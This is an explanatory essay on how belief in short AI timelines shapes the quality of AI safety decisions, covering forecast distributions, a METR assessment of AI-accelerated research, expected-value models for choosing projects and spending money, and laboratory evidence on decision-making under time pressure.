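# How belief in short AI timelines affects the quality of safety decisions

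## What are AI timelines, and what makes a decision good or bad?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability. For planning, the most important level is transformative AI, which could change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have short timelines, meaning they see a substantial chance that transformative AI will arrive within the next few years. This belief affects which research they start, which laws they ask for, whether they finish a degree, and how long a company tests a model before releasing it. It may direct effort to where it is most useful, but it may also lead people who feel that time is running out to think less carefully, take more risks and push others into a race.

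Both could be true of the same person in the same week. To see how, we need fairly exact definitions of a timeline and a good decision.

### Why a single year misstates a timeline

In conversation, people usually give an AI timeline as a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues against this habit in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo assigned a probability to each year in which AI might first match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because the distribution has a long tail towards later dates. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to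 some point after 2050.

None of these numbers is enough by itself. Kokotajlo thought the AI he was forecasting would probably not arrive by 2028. Most listeners would take "four years", the time to his median, to mean three to five years, but he gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who assumed the most likely term, the next one, would be relying on something Kokotajlo thought 65% likely to be false.

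Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and many readers took the year in its title as a prediction. Seven months later, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The newsletter Multiplier gives an example in which planning around a single year is also misleading. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make each later year of work 40% more useful, up to the end of 2036. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, going straight into a job gives seven years of work, and the degree gives five years worth 1.4 each, which is also seven. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the student loses two years of work and gains nothing. If it arrives after 2036, the degree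 gives eight years worth 1.4 each, or 11.2, compared with ten without it. The median date alone shows only a tie, but when the newsletter spreads the probability over several presidential terms, the degree comes out barely ahead. A different distribution could reverse that result, as could counting work for more in some futures than in others. Ord concludes more generally that plans should take the full range of dates into account.

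A distribution also needs a milestone, because people who seem to disagree about dates are sometimes forecasting different events. Multiplier reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some exists because AI research is only a small part of remote work.

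The meaning of "short" has changed too. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines thought that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it coming in the next 30. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, observed that forecasts from both industry leaders and traditional sceptics had since moved to between three and twenty years. Toner recalls a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, a view that even a sceptic could hold by 2025. A claim about "people with short timelines" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the number of years.

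### Where matters stood in December 2026

Recent forecasts turn largely on one question: how much AI already speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published what it had learned about this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, recounts, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively credited some 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,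 AI that builds better AI.)

That is strong evidence that something has changed, but much weaker evidence of how much. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Much of the data concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not show the same pattern. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

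Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is as much progress in one year as the company would see in two at its baseline pace, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it. Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or one that it expects, and it relied on expectation. Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmark trends lag, and by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, since the filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

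The judgement was close in any case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the line, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this date is a target, not a forecast. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its researchers' output of code and experiments.

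Kokotajlo's forecast has moved since Ord described it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress during 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to the one in Ord's example, range from 35% to 65%.

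The size of the jump matters as much as its direction. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put under 4% on an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures. Most of their simple extrapolations land between July 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because several of them use Anthropic's data about itself and the METR report influenced the team more than any other source. The team's new forecast also still leaves between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance that the more demanding milestone comes in 2028 or later.

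Recent history gives some support to short AI timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical prediction) had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies a little faster. Advances that those executives expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results cover near-term capabilities and leave open how soon those capabilities will have transformative effects.

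### Judging a decision without knowing how it ends

Decision quality is how well a decision uses the evidence, options and values available when somebody makes it, regardless of how things turn out. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving people out of the exposed district would cost 10 million, and that leaving them there through an eruption would do damage worth 200 million. The expected loss from staying is 20% of 200 million, or 40 million, so the mayor moves them. The volcano then stays quiet, which had an 80% chance of happening. Shops close and the mayor loses the next election. Moving people was still a good decision given the risk, and ignoring the warning would have been a bad one, even though it would have saved the money and the mayor's job.

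Decisions about AI mostly have to be judged by process, because transformative AI will arrive at most once. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days given a 30% chance, but we can't do the same for a forecast that AI will arrive by 2028. Judging by process does let anyone whose plan fails insist that the reasoning was fine. The best protection against this is to write down the probabilities, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them before the result is known. Outcomes still count as evidence when there are many of them, so scoring a large batch of small forecasts, as Todd did, is worthwhile.

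The same standard applies to choosing a timeline. A minister who hears that experts disagree and picks the date that suits the budget has decided badly, regardless of what happens later. So has a researcher who adopts a 2027 timeline because their colleagues believe it.

### How the belief reaches a decision

Belief in short timelines can affect a decision in three ways. First, it can change which choice is correct. As probability shifts towards 2028, the prospective student above has more reason to skip the degree, even if they are perfectly calm.

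Belief in short timelines can also change how people think when they make decisions. It can create perceived urgency, the sense that little time remains to act, whether or not that is true. This might make people dither less or check their work less. Lifland and colleagues say at the start of their November forecast that they published quickly because the topic was urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors. Publishing quickly was reasonable if they are right that no likely error would overturn the main conclusions, but they made that judgement in a hurry too.

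Other people also react to published timelines. A company that announces when it expects an automated researcher gives its rivals a reason to hurry and governments a reason to step in. Someone who names a year in a warning can lose credibility once that year has passed. Anthropic made its redactions out of a similar worry, that evidence which would help the public judge how fast AI is moving might also help competitors move faster.

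The effects can point in different directions. Speed may be the right policy, and someone who recognizes this may still go faster than the policy requires. The effects also require different kinds of evidence. We can work out by reasoning how a date changes the best choice, but we need experiments to learn how urgency affects judgement, and we must rely mostly on the historical record to learn how rivals and voters react.

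A person's response to a belief in short timelines can be sound or unsound whether or not the belief is right, so there are four combinations. A probability distribution is rarely simply right or wrong, so "right" here means that transformative AI arrives within the few years to which the person gave most of the probability.

Suppose the student thinks AI will very likely arrive by the end of 2028, takes the job in January 2027, and AI arrives on that schedule. The belief was right, the response was sound, and the student did two years of useful work in time the degree would have taken up.

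Suppose a company's managers correctly expect AI to automate their research within a year. They cancel a two-week test of the system that monitors their models because they think there is no time for it. The decision is unsound even though their forecast is right, because a year leaves enough time for a two-week test.

American controls on chip exports to China may prove to have been a sound decision based on a wrong belief about when AI would arrive. According to Ord, the White House considered, while drafting them, that they might push China into building its own chip industry, but it focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI comes only in 2035, China will have had 13 years to improve its chipmaking, and the policy may look like a blunder. The decision would still have been sound if officials weighed that risk fairly against the chance that AI would arrive early. Anyone who judged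 decisions only by whether AI came early would blame these officials despite their care, while giving credit to managers who acted hastily.

Ord uses himself as an example of someone who held a wrong belief and responded to it unsoundly. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that powerful AI might be too close, but he wrote it anyway and there was time for it to have an effect. He later decided that there was no time for another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to make a difference, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at about one in five.

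## If timelines are short, what should people do differently?

Suppose someone is calm, and no rival or voter will react to their decision. They are considering a six-year project and have just come to believe that AI may arrive in two years. That belief should change their plan only if it changes how much good they can expect from each option.

There is a standard way to work this out. For every possible arrival date, multiply the probability of that date by the good the option would do if the date were true, then add up the results. If p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at date t, and V(a, t) is the payoff of option a in that case, then

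value of a = sum over all t of p(t) × V(a, t)

and the best option is the one with the highest total. Timelines enter only through p. Two people with identical timelines can still disagree about V, and some of what sounds like argument about dates is really argument about payoffs.

### Where the choice flips

A hypothetical research group can either build safety tests for today's models, which is quick, or found a new research field, which is slow. AI may arrive early, late or somewhere in between. The payoffs here are illustrative.

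| | Early (30%) | Middle (40%) | Late (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Slow project | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6.2 |

The slow project scores higher, 6.2 to 5.2, even though it achieves nothing if AI comes early. The quick project scores higher once the chance of early arrival exceeds 4/11, or about 36%, provided the chances of middle and late arrival stay in a ratio of four to three.

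A mistaken belief harms the group only if the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of that line. If the true chance is 10% and the group believes 30%, it is wrong by a factor of three but still makes the right choice. If the true chance is 30% and the group believes 40%, it picks the quick project and loses 1.0. If the true chance is 50% and the group believes 30%, it picks a slow project worth 4.4 over a quick one worth 6.6 and loses about 2.1. This loss is larger only because 50% is further from the line than 30% is, so it doesn't follow that complacency is generally worse than alarm. The size of the loss also doesn't depend on how extreme the mistaken belief is. A group that believes 90% when the truth is 30% also loses exactly 1.0.

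More forecasting is worth doing only when it might change someone's decision. If a group puts the chance of short timelines between 40% and 70%, and a quick project is the better choice anywhere in that range, it can start the project without refining the estimate. Funders have a harder time because they can divide their money in any proportion, so a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong split.

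The choice between projects can depend as much on their payoffs as on forecasts. If the quick project would achieve 20 in the early case, instead of the 10 shown in the table, the probability of the early case above which it is the better choice drops from 36% to 22%. How much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true is usually called its leverage.

The master's degree in public policy, which came out barely ahead when the student spread the probability over presidential terms, is a realistic case. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* also considers when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, since some of these will come well after the technology arrives. Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. With the degree, the student would gain 18 points by being 40% more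 useful in the middle period and lose the 15 points before 2029, so the degree is still the better choice.

Multiplier then counts work done before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in the following years, which makes the degree much the worse option. On these figures, any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the result. The figure of three is a crude estimate based on answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and the newsletter says it may be totally wrong. But even if the true multiplier were half as large, the degree would still be the worse option.

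### Reasons to give early arrival extra weight

One person's safety work would count for more if AI comes soon, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. If AI arrives in 2028, only the people already paying attention will have had time to do anything about it, whereas by 2045 governments and thousands of researchers will probably have joined them.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable to suppose that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of an extra year of work is then inversely proportional to how much other work people will do. To compare work aimed at AI arriving early with work aimed at it arriving late, he multiplied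 three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late, how well aimed today's work would be in each case, and how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one.

He took "soon" to mean within 20 years and "later" to mean 20 to 70 years away. The median guesses from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early arrival therefore came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though his colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

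The factor of 1.5 in that product is for predictability. If AI comes soon, we probably know which companies will build it, roughly what techniques they will use and who will be in government. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* called the opposite condition nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger came from another kind or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too far ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

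Option value is another reason to prepare for short timelines. People who prepare for transformative AI in 2028 can switch to slower plans if it hasn't arrived by 2031, with some experience and probably some colleagues to help, whereas people who prepare for 2040 have no fallback if it arrives in 2028. But this advantage applies only to slow plans that can start late, and many can't.

Two people with the same timelines could give a young researcher opposite advice if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still fear that AI will arrive suddenly and catch everyone unprepared. In that case, most of the danger they see lies in the early years, and they should focus their work there. Someone who thinks an early arrival is almost certainly fatal may conclude that the futures anyone can still save are mostly ones where AI arrives late, and focus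 on those instead.

### What later arrival makes possible

The main argument for working on longer timelines is that early efforts can grow. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work later. Money can earn a return, students can become researchers who train more students, and an organisation heading in the wrong direction gains most by changing course early. Some work also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this last point, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

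He concluded in 2014 that the next decade should go mainly to building up people, money and influence, with research on specific risks to follow. That was sensible advice given the survey he relied on, in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 has to reverse much of it, because a movement that needs ten years to grow won't have that long. Money and political influence keep more of their value than specialised knowledge because people can redirect them once the problem becomes clearer.

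Cotton-Barratt built a second model to capture growth. It assumes that extra work today raises all later work by the same percentage, so the benefit depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on when AI arrives. The median guess was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at early arrival.

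He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. In both, the case for early work strengthens in proportion to the probability that AI arrives early, so each model has a threshold above which early work is the better choice. With his median guesses, that threshold is about 6% in the first model and 25% in the second. Anyone who now thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years exceeds both thresholds.

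I would not lean hard on this, however, because the other inputs are old guesses from five people.

Their estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt warned that using one person's guesses instead of another's could reverse the answer.

### What a rescued future would be worth

These arguments all compare how much people can reduce a risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, which most of the debate had left out. For example, preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then rules the world.

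The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Capabilities then rise fast, the American government has made no major investment in safety, and no binding international agreement exists. If it happens by the end of 2035, China may well be ahead, today's leading companies may have lost their place, and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the final acceleration in AI progress is probably slower.

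Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact is how much someone reduces the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Trajectory impact is how much someone improves that future, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI, multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids takeover. Success on either problem is therefore worth more when the other is going well.

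To estimate the value of a future without takeover, they assumed that nearly all of it comes from reaching an outcome close to the best possible one. They each guessed the chance of overcoming each of four obstacles to that outcome, then multiplied the four chances.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
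| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Putting good enough values in power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The future comes out 29% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's numbers and 54% by MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. Against 2045, the advantage of 2035 is 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to nearly 0.16, which would cut her 93% to about 75%.)

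Taylor and MacAskill blame the low value of the 2027 future mainly on extreme concentration of power, because a very fast acceleration could let one company or government seize control. For the 2045 timeline, they blame the greater influence of authoritarian states, especially China. But in the table, the better odds of avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people make the 2035 future only 5–8% more valuable than the 2027 one. Most of the difference in value between those two futures comes from the rows on values and reflection. Milder concentrations of power also affect the values row. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection.

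What people should do depends on what they can offer. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition, because skilled people will be the scarce resource if time is short. Funders probably don't meet it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a slower acceleration might give them a long period in which they could pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders lean towards 2035. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should lean towards dates such as 2045, since humanity is more likely to have survived. Taylor and MacAskill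 are unsure whether such improvements get easier with time, because people will understand the problems better by then, but the safety community will probably have lost some of its access to the leading companies.

They call these estimates rough, and say that repeating the exercise on a different day could easily have ranked the short timeline higher. They care more about the idea that one should count the value of the future at all than about the numbers. They also deliberately leave aside how likely each date is, and forecasters' disagreements about that are large compared with a 30–50% difference in value. A researcher who thinks the 2027 case is twice as likely as the 2035 case, and who could reduce the risk equally in both, should still work on 2027.

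### Spending money early or keeping it

Funders have to decide how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all AI safety money and can spend it on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or save it and earn a return. In the model, the chance of success rises slowly as preparation improves, then steeply, then slowly again. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AI arrives then, discounts later dates slightly, and adds up the results, which is the expected-value rule in continuous form.

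Assuming AI safety is of medium difficulty, the best plan was to spend about 30% of the funder's capital each year during the 2020s if the median arrival date was 2030, about 12% if it was 2040, and 10% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3%. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success, in relative terms, by 39% with the 2030 median and by 15% with the 2040 median.

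The advice to spend faster when timelines are shorter is easier to believe than the specific amounts. An earlier toy model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also recommended faster spending on shorter timelines, but only 5% a year when the median was a decade away. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook gave some of them no more than five minutes' thought. The model also largely ignores safety research funded by others. Its estimate of the available money started from a total that included 17 billion dollars belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month, which also shows that saving money carries risks.

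In Cook and Corlouer's model, people who think early arrival is nearly hopeless are only occasionally right to save everything for later. Saving is right only if the chance of success is low now but could improve steeply over the next few decades, and there is little danger that something else will go wrong in the meantime. Influence also has to stay affordable or not matter much.

A belief in short timelines can also be a reason to delay giving. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. He reasoned that investments in AI could grow enormously by then, and that donors could hire AI systems to do the work of human staff. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, argues for 30–50% because many future donors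 already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow too. In its example, a billion dollars that is half of a year's giving now could grow tenfold but then make up only a hundredth of the total.

Manifund also points out that new organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust, and it doubts that people will still have much influence by the time AI can replace them. MacAskill partly agrees, since he favours spending now on whatever will help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund thinks ordinary grants mostly do that already. Even if the two sides agreed on timelines, they could still disagree about how much a donation in 2030 would achieve.

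### Hedging without betting everything

Ord recommends planning for the full range of dates, but this leaves open how much weight the early ones should get. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he distinguishes hedging from betting. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least prepared then. Betting means acting as though AI will come early. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have moved from hedging to betting, but admits it is hard to know what the whole field is doing.

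His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. On that forecast, the second book he decided against would have lost only about 20% of its expected value. If a slow project has probability p of being too late, it must be 1/(1 − p) times as valuable, if it is finished in time, to match a quick project that works equally well whenever AI arrives. That multiple is 1.25 when p is 20%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%.

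When few people are preparing for AI to come early, a slow project must be better to be worth choosing over quick work. If quick work does three times as much good when AI comes early, which is Multiplier's figure, the slow project must be 1.75 times as good at a 20% risk of early AI and four times as good at 50%. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose half its value, but says some slow projects would do 10 or 100 times as much good before that loss. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

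The evidence for those large multiples is thin. Ord gives two examples. Giving What We Can, which he helped launch in 2009, has since been joined by more than 10,000 people, and AI governance grew from one researcher's proposal into a field with hundreds of practitioners. Both are successes, and he doesn't list the slow projects that failed. Forecasts from late 2026 put the chance of AI surpassing top experts before 2028 as high as 65%. Someone who accepts that figure would need a multiple of nearly three without the allowance for neglect, and between six and seven with it. Only exceptional slow projects would reach those multiples.

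People can do the urgent work now and leave for later, if there is time, any research that a larger and better-informed group could do just as well in 2032. This doesn't work for projects that need years to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At 25%, a movement that starts three years late will, at any later date, be about half the size it would otherwise have been. A politician who might hold high office in 2035 needs to win a junior office first, and building a community of safety researchers in China will probably take many years whenever it begins.

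So someone has to do slow work during the years when it looks least urgent, but not everyone does. Ord recommends that individuals specialise and that the field as a whole makes sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts the work roughly by when it becomes useful. Changing policy inside AI companies can help even on very short timelines, American government policy is useful on nearly all of them, and Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that a new graduate and a senior official should time their efforts differently, because the official has far more influence today. Graduates needn't all wait, though, since Todd also thinks people can move into useful work on AI within months.

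Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has a team that plans only for transformative AI within the next few years, while other teams hedge across dates, according to its head of grantmaking for AI and biosecurity in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. The head of grantmaking's own timelines have shortened, but he or she thinks most of the work is also worth doing if timelines are long.

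Governments mostly ignore the possibility that timelines are short. In the same podcast interview, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that this is a bigger mistake than the overconfidence he sees among his colleagues. He returned to the town beside the volcano, where some experts now expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. It should also start on the earthworks, because they could save the town if the eruption is ten years away.

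## What does time pressure do to the way people think?

So far we have assumed that the student deciding whether to take a master's degree calculates calmly. Someone who feels that time is running out may calculate differently, or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where psychologists give volunteers seconds or minutes to answer. Political scientists have also studied a few crises in which leaders had days to decide. People with short AI timelines differ from both groups because they may believe for years that time is short. We therefore need to know how each effect works before we can guess whether it applies to them.

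### What a faster answer costs

Answering faster is sometimes reasonable. Psychologists usually describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a volunteer has to say whether a group of dots is drifting left or right among others that move at random. In the model, the volunteer keeps a running total of how far the noisy evidence favours one answer over the other, and answers when the total reaches a boundary on either side. The closer the boundaries are, the faster the volunteer answers and the more often they are wrong.

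Let a be the distance from the starting point to either boundary, v the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and s the amount of noise. Then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. With v and s both set to 1, a boundary of 1 gives 88% accuracy and an average decision time of 0.76 units. Halving the boundary cuts the time to 0.23 units and accuracy to 73%. The volunteer saves about 70% of the time and gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy.

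Whether halving the boundary is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes and delays do. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, uses a rule that adds the two harms together. In this example, halving the boundary saves 0.53 units of time and adds 0.15 mistakes per decision, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake does less harm than a delay of about 3.5 units. If one unit were ten days, a company should accept the hastier safety test only if a wrong answer would do less harm than about 35 days of delay.

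Haste can be the better strategy when decisions keep coming and the aim is to get as many right as possible. If the next problem appears one unit of time after each answer, the hasty volunteer gets 0.59 right per unit and the careful one 0.50. If the gap is five units, the careful volunteer gets more right, 0.153 per unit against 0.140. Haste therefore suits someone sorting a long queue of bug reports better than someone making a single irreversible choice.

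Delay is also worthless when no evidence is coming in, so if v is zero, the best policy is to guess at once. If the evidence sometimes points steadily in the wrong direction, raising the boundary can't remove all the errors. A government that waits a year before acting on AI gains from the wait only if it gets evidence relevant to its decision in that time.

With a fixed deadline, each extra unit of time improves accuracy less than the last, so shortening the deadline does the most harm to decisions that were already quick. On the same settings, a volunteer who must answer after one unit of time is right 84% of the time, after two units 92%, and after four units 98%. Cutting the deadline from four units to two lowers accuracy by six points, while cutting it from one unit to half a unit lowers accuracy by eight, although it saves only a quarter as much time.

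Volunteers in these tasks don't generally decide too quickly. Bogacz and colleagues describe one experiment in which people waited for close to the optimal amount of evidence before deciding, and others in which they were more careful than the rewards justified. Too much care can reduce people's winnings. *When time is money* reports experiments that had no deadline, but in which every moment of delay reduced what people could win. People who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort.

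However, *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices between two answers, and it treats a task lasting several seconds as an exception. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* also reports patterns that don't fit the usual assumption that hurrying only moves the boundary. In more complex decisions, people in a hurry also change what they look at.

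### Looking at less

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) reports an experiment on time pressure. Students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. The payoffs and their probabilities were hidden behind 20 boxes on a computer screen. A box stayed open only while the student pointed at it with a mouse, so the experimenters could record every look. Each student made 40 choices, half of them under a time limit, which was 15 seconds for sixteen students and 25 seconds for another ten. The accuracy score runs from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always picking the gamble with the highest expected value.

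| | No limit, then 15 seconds | No limit, then 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0, then 16.7 | 37.3, then 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67, then 0.49 | 0.65, then 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time on the likeliest outcome | 37%, then 40% | 31%, then 33% |
| Accuracy | 0.62, then 0.48 | No clear overall change |

Without a limit, the students had time to go back and check. With 25 seconds, they mostly read faster. With 15 seconds, they didn't open all the boxes on the screen. They also moved slightly towards comparing all four gambles on one outcome at a time instead of assessing each gamble as a whole, though this shift fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Payne and colleagues suggest that as the limit shrinks, people first speed up, then ignore the less important information, and only then change their method.

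Changing method can be the right response to time pressure, because someone with very little time does better to look briefly at every option than to study only a couple thoroughly. Payne and colleagues also tested ten decision rules on thousands of computer-generated problems, capping the number of mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. The fullest rule weighs every feature of every option, which took an average of 28 steps in the smallest problems and 400 in the largest. A much simpler rule discards any option that falls short on the most important feature, then moves to the next feature. When the cap was 50 steps, the full rule lost most of its accuracy because it often ran out of steps before reaching some of the options. The simple rule's score fell from 0.69 to 0.56, and the rule was the best of the ten in three of the four kinds of problem.

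The students seem to have learned some of this during the session. Nearly all the accuracy they lost under time pressure was lost in the first half, and by the second half they scored about as well with 15 seconds as with no limit. In the time-limited problems where one outcome was much more likely than the rest, students who compared gambles one outcome at a time also scored higher. This is encouraging, but these were small groups of undergraduates facing the same kind of problem repeatedly. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model gets far fewer than 20 practice rounds, so the first half of the session is the better comparison.

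Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage later found that time pressure narrowed people's search for information in the same way when they had to infer facts instead of choosing what they preferred, so this effect is fairly well established. It is less clear that people choose simple methods cleverly, because someone with time for only a few pieces of information has no other method available.

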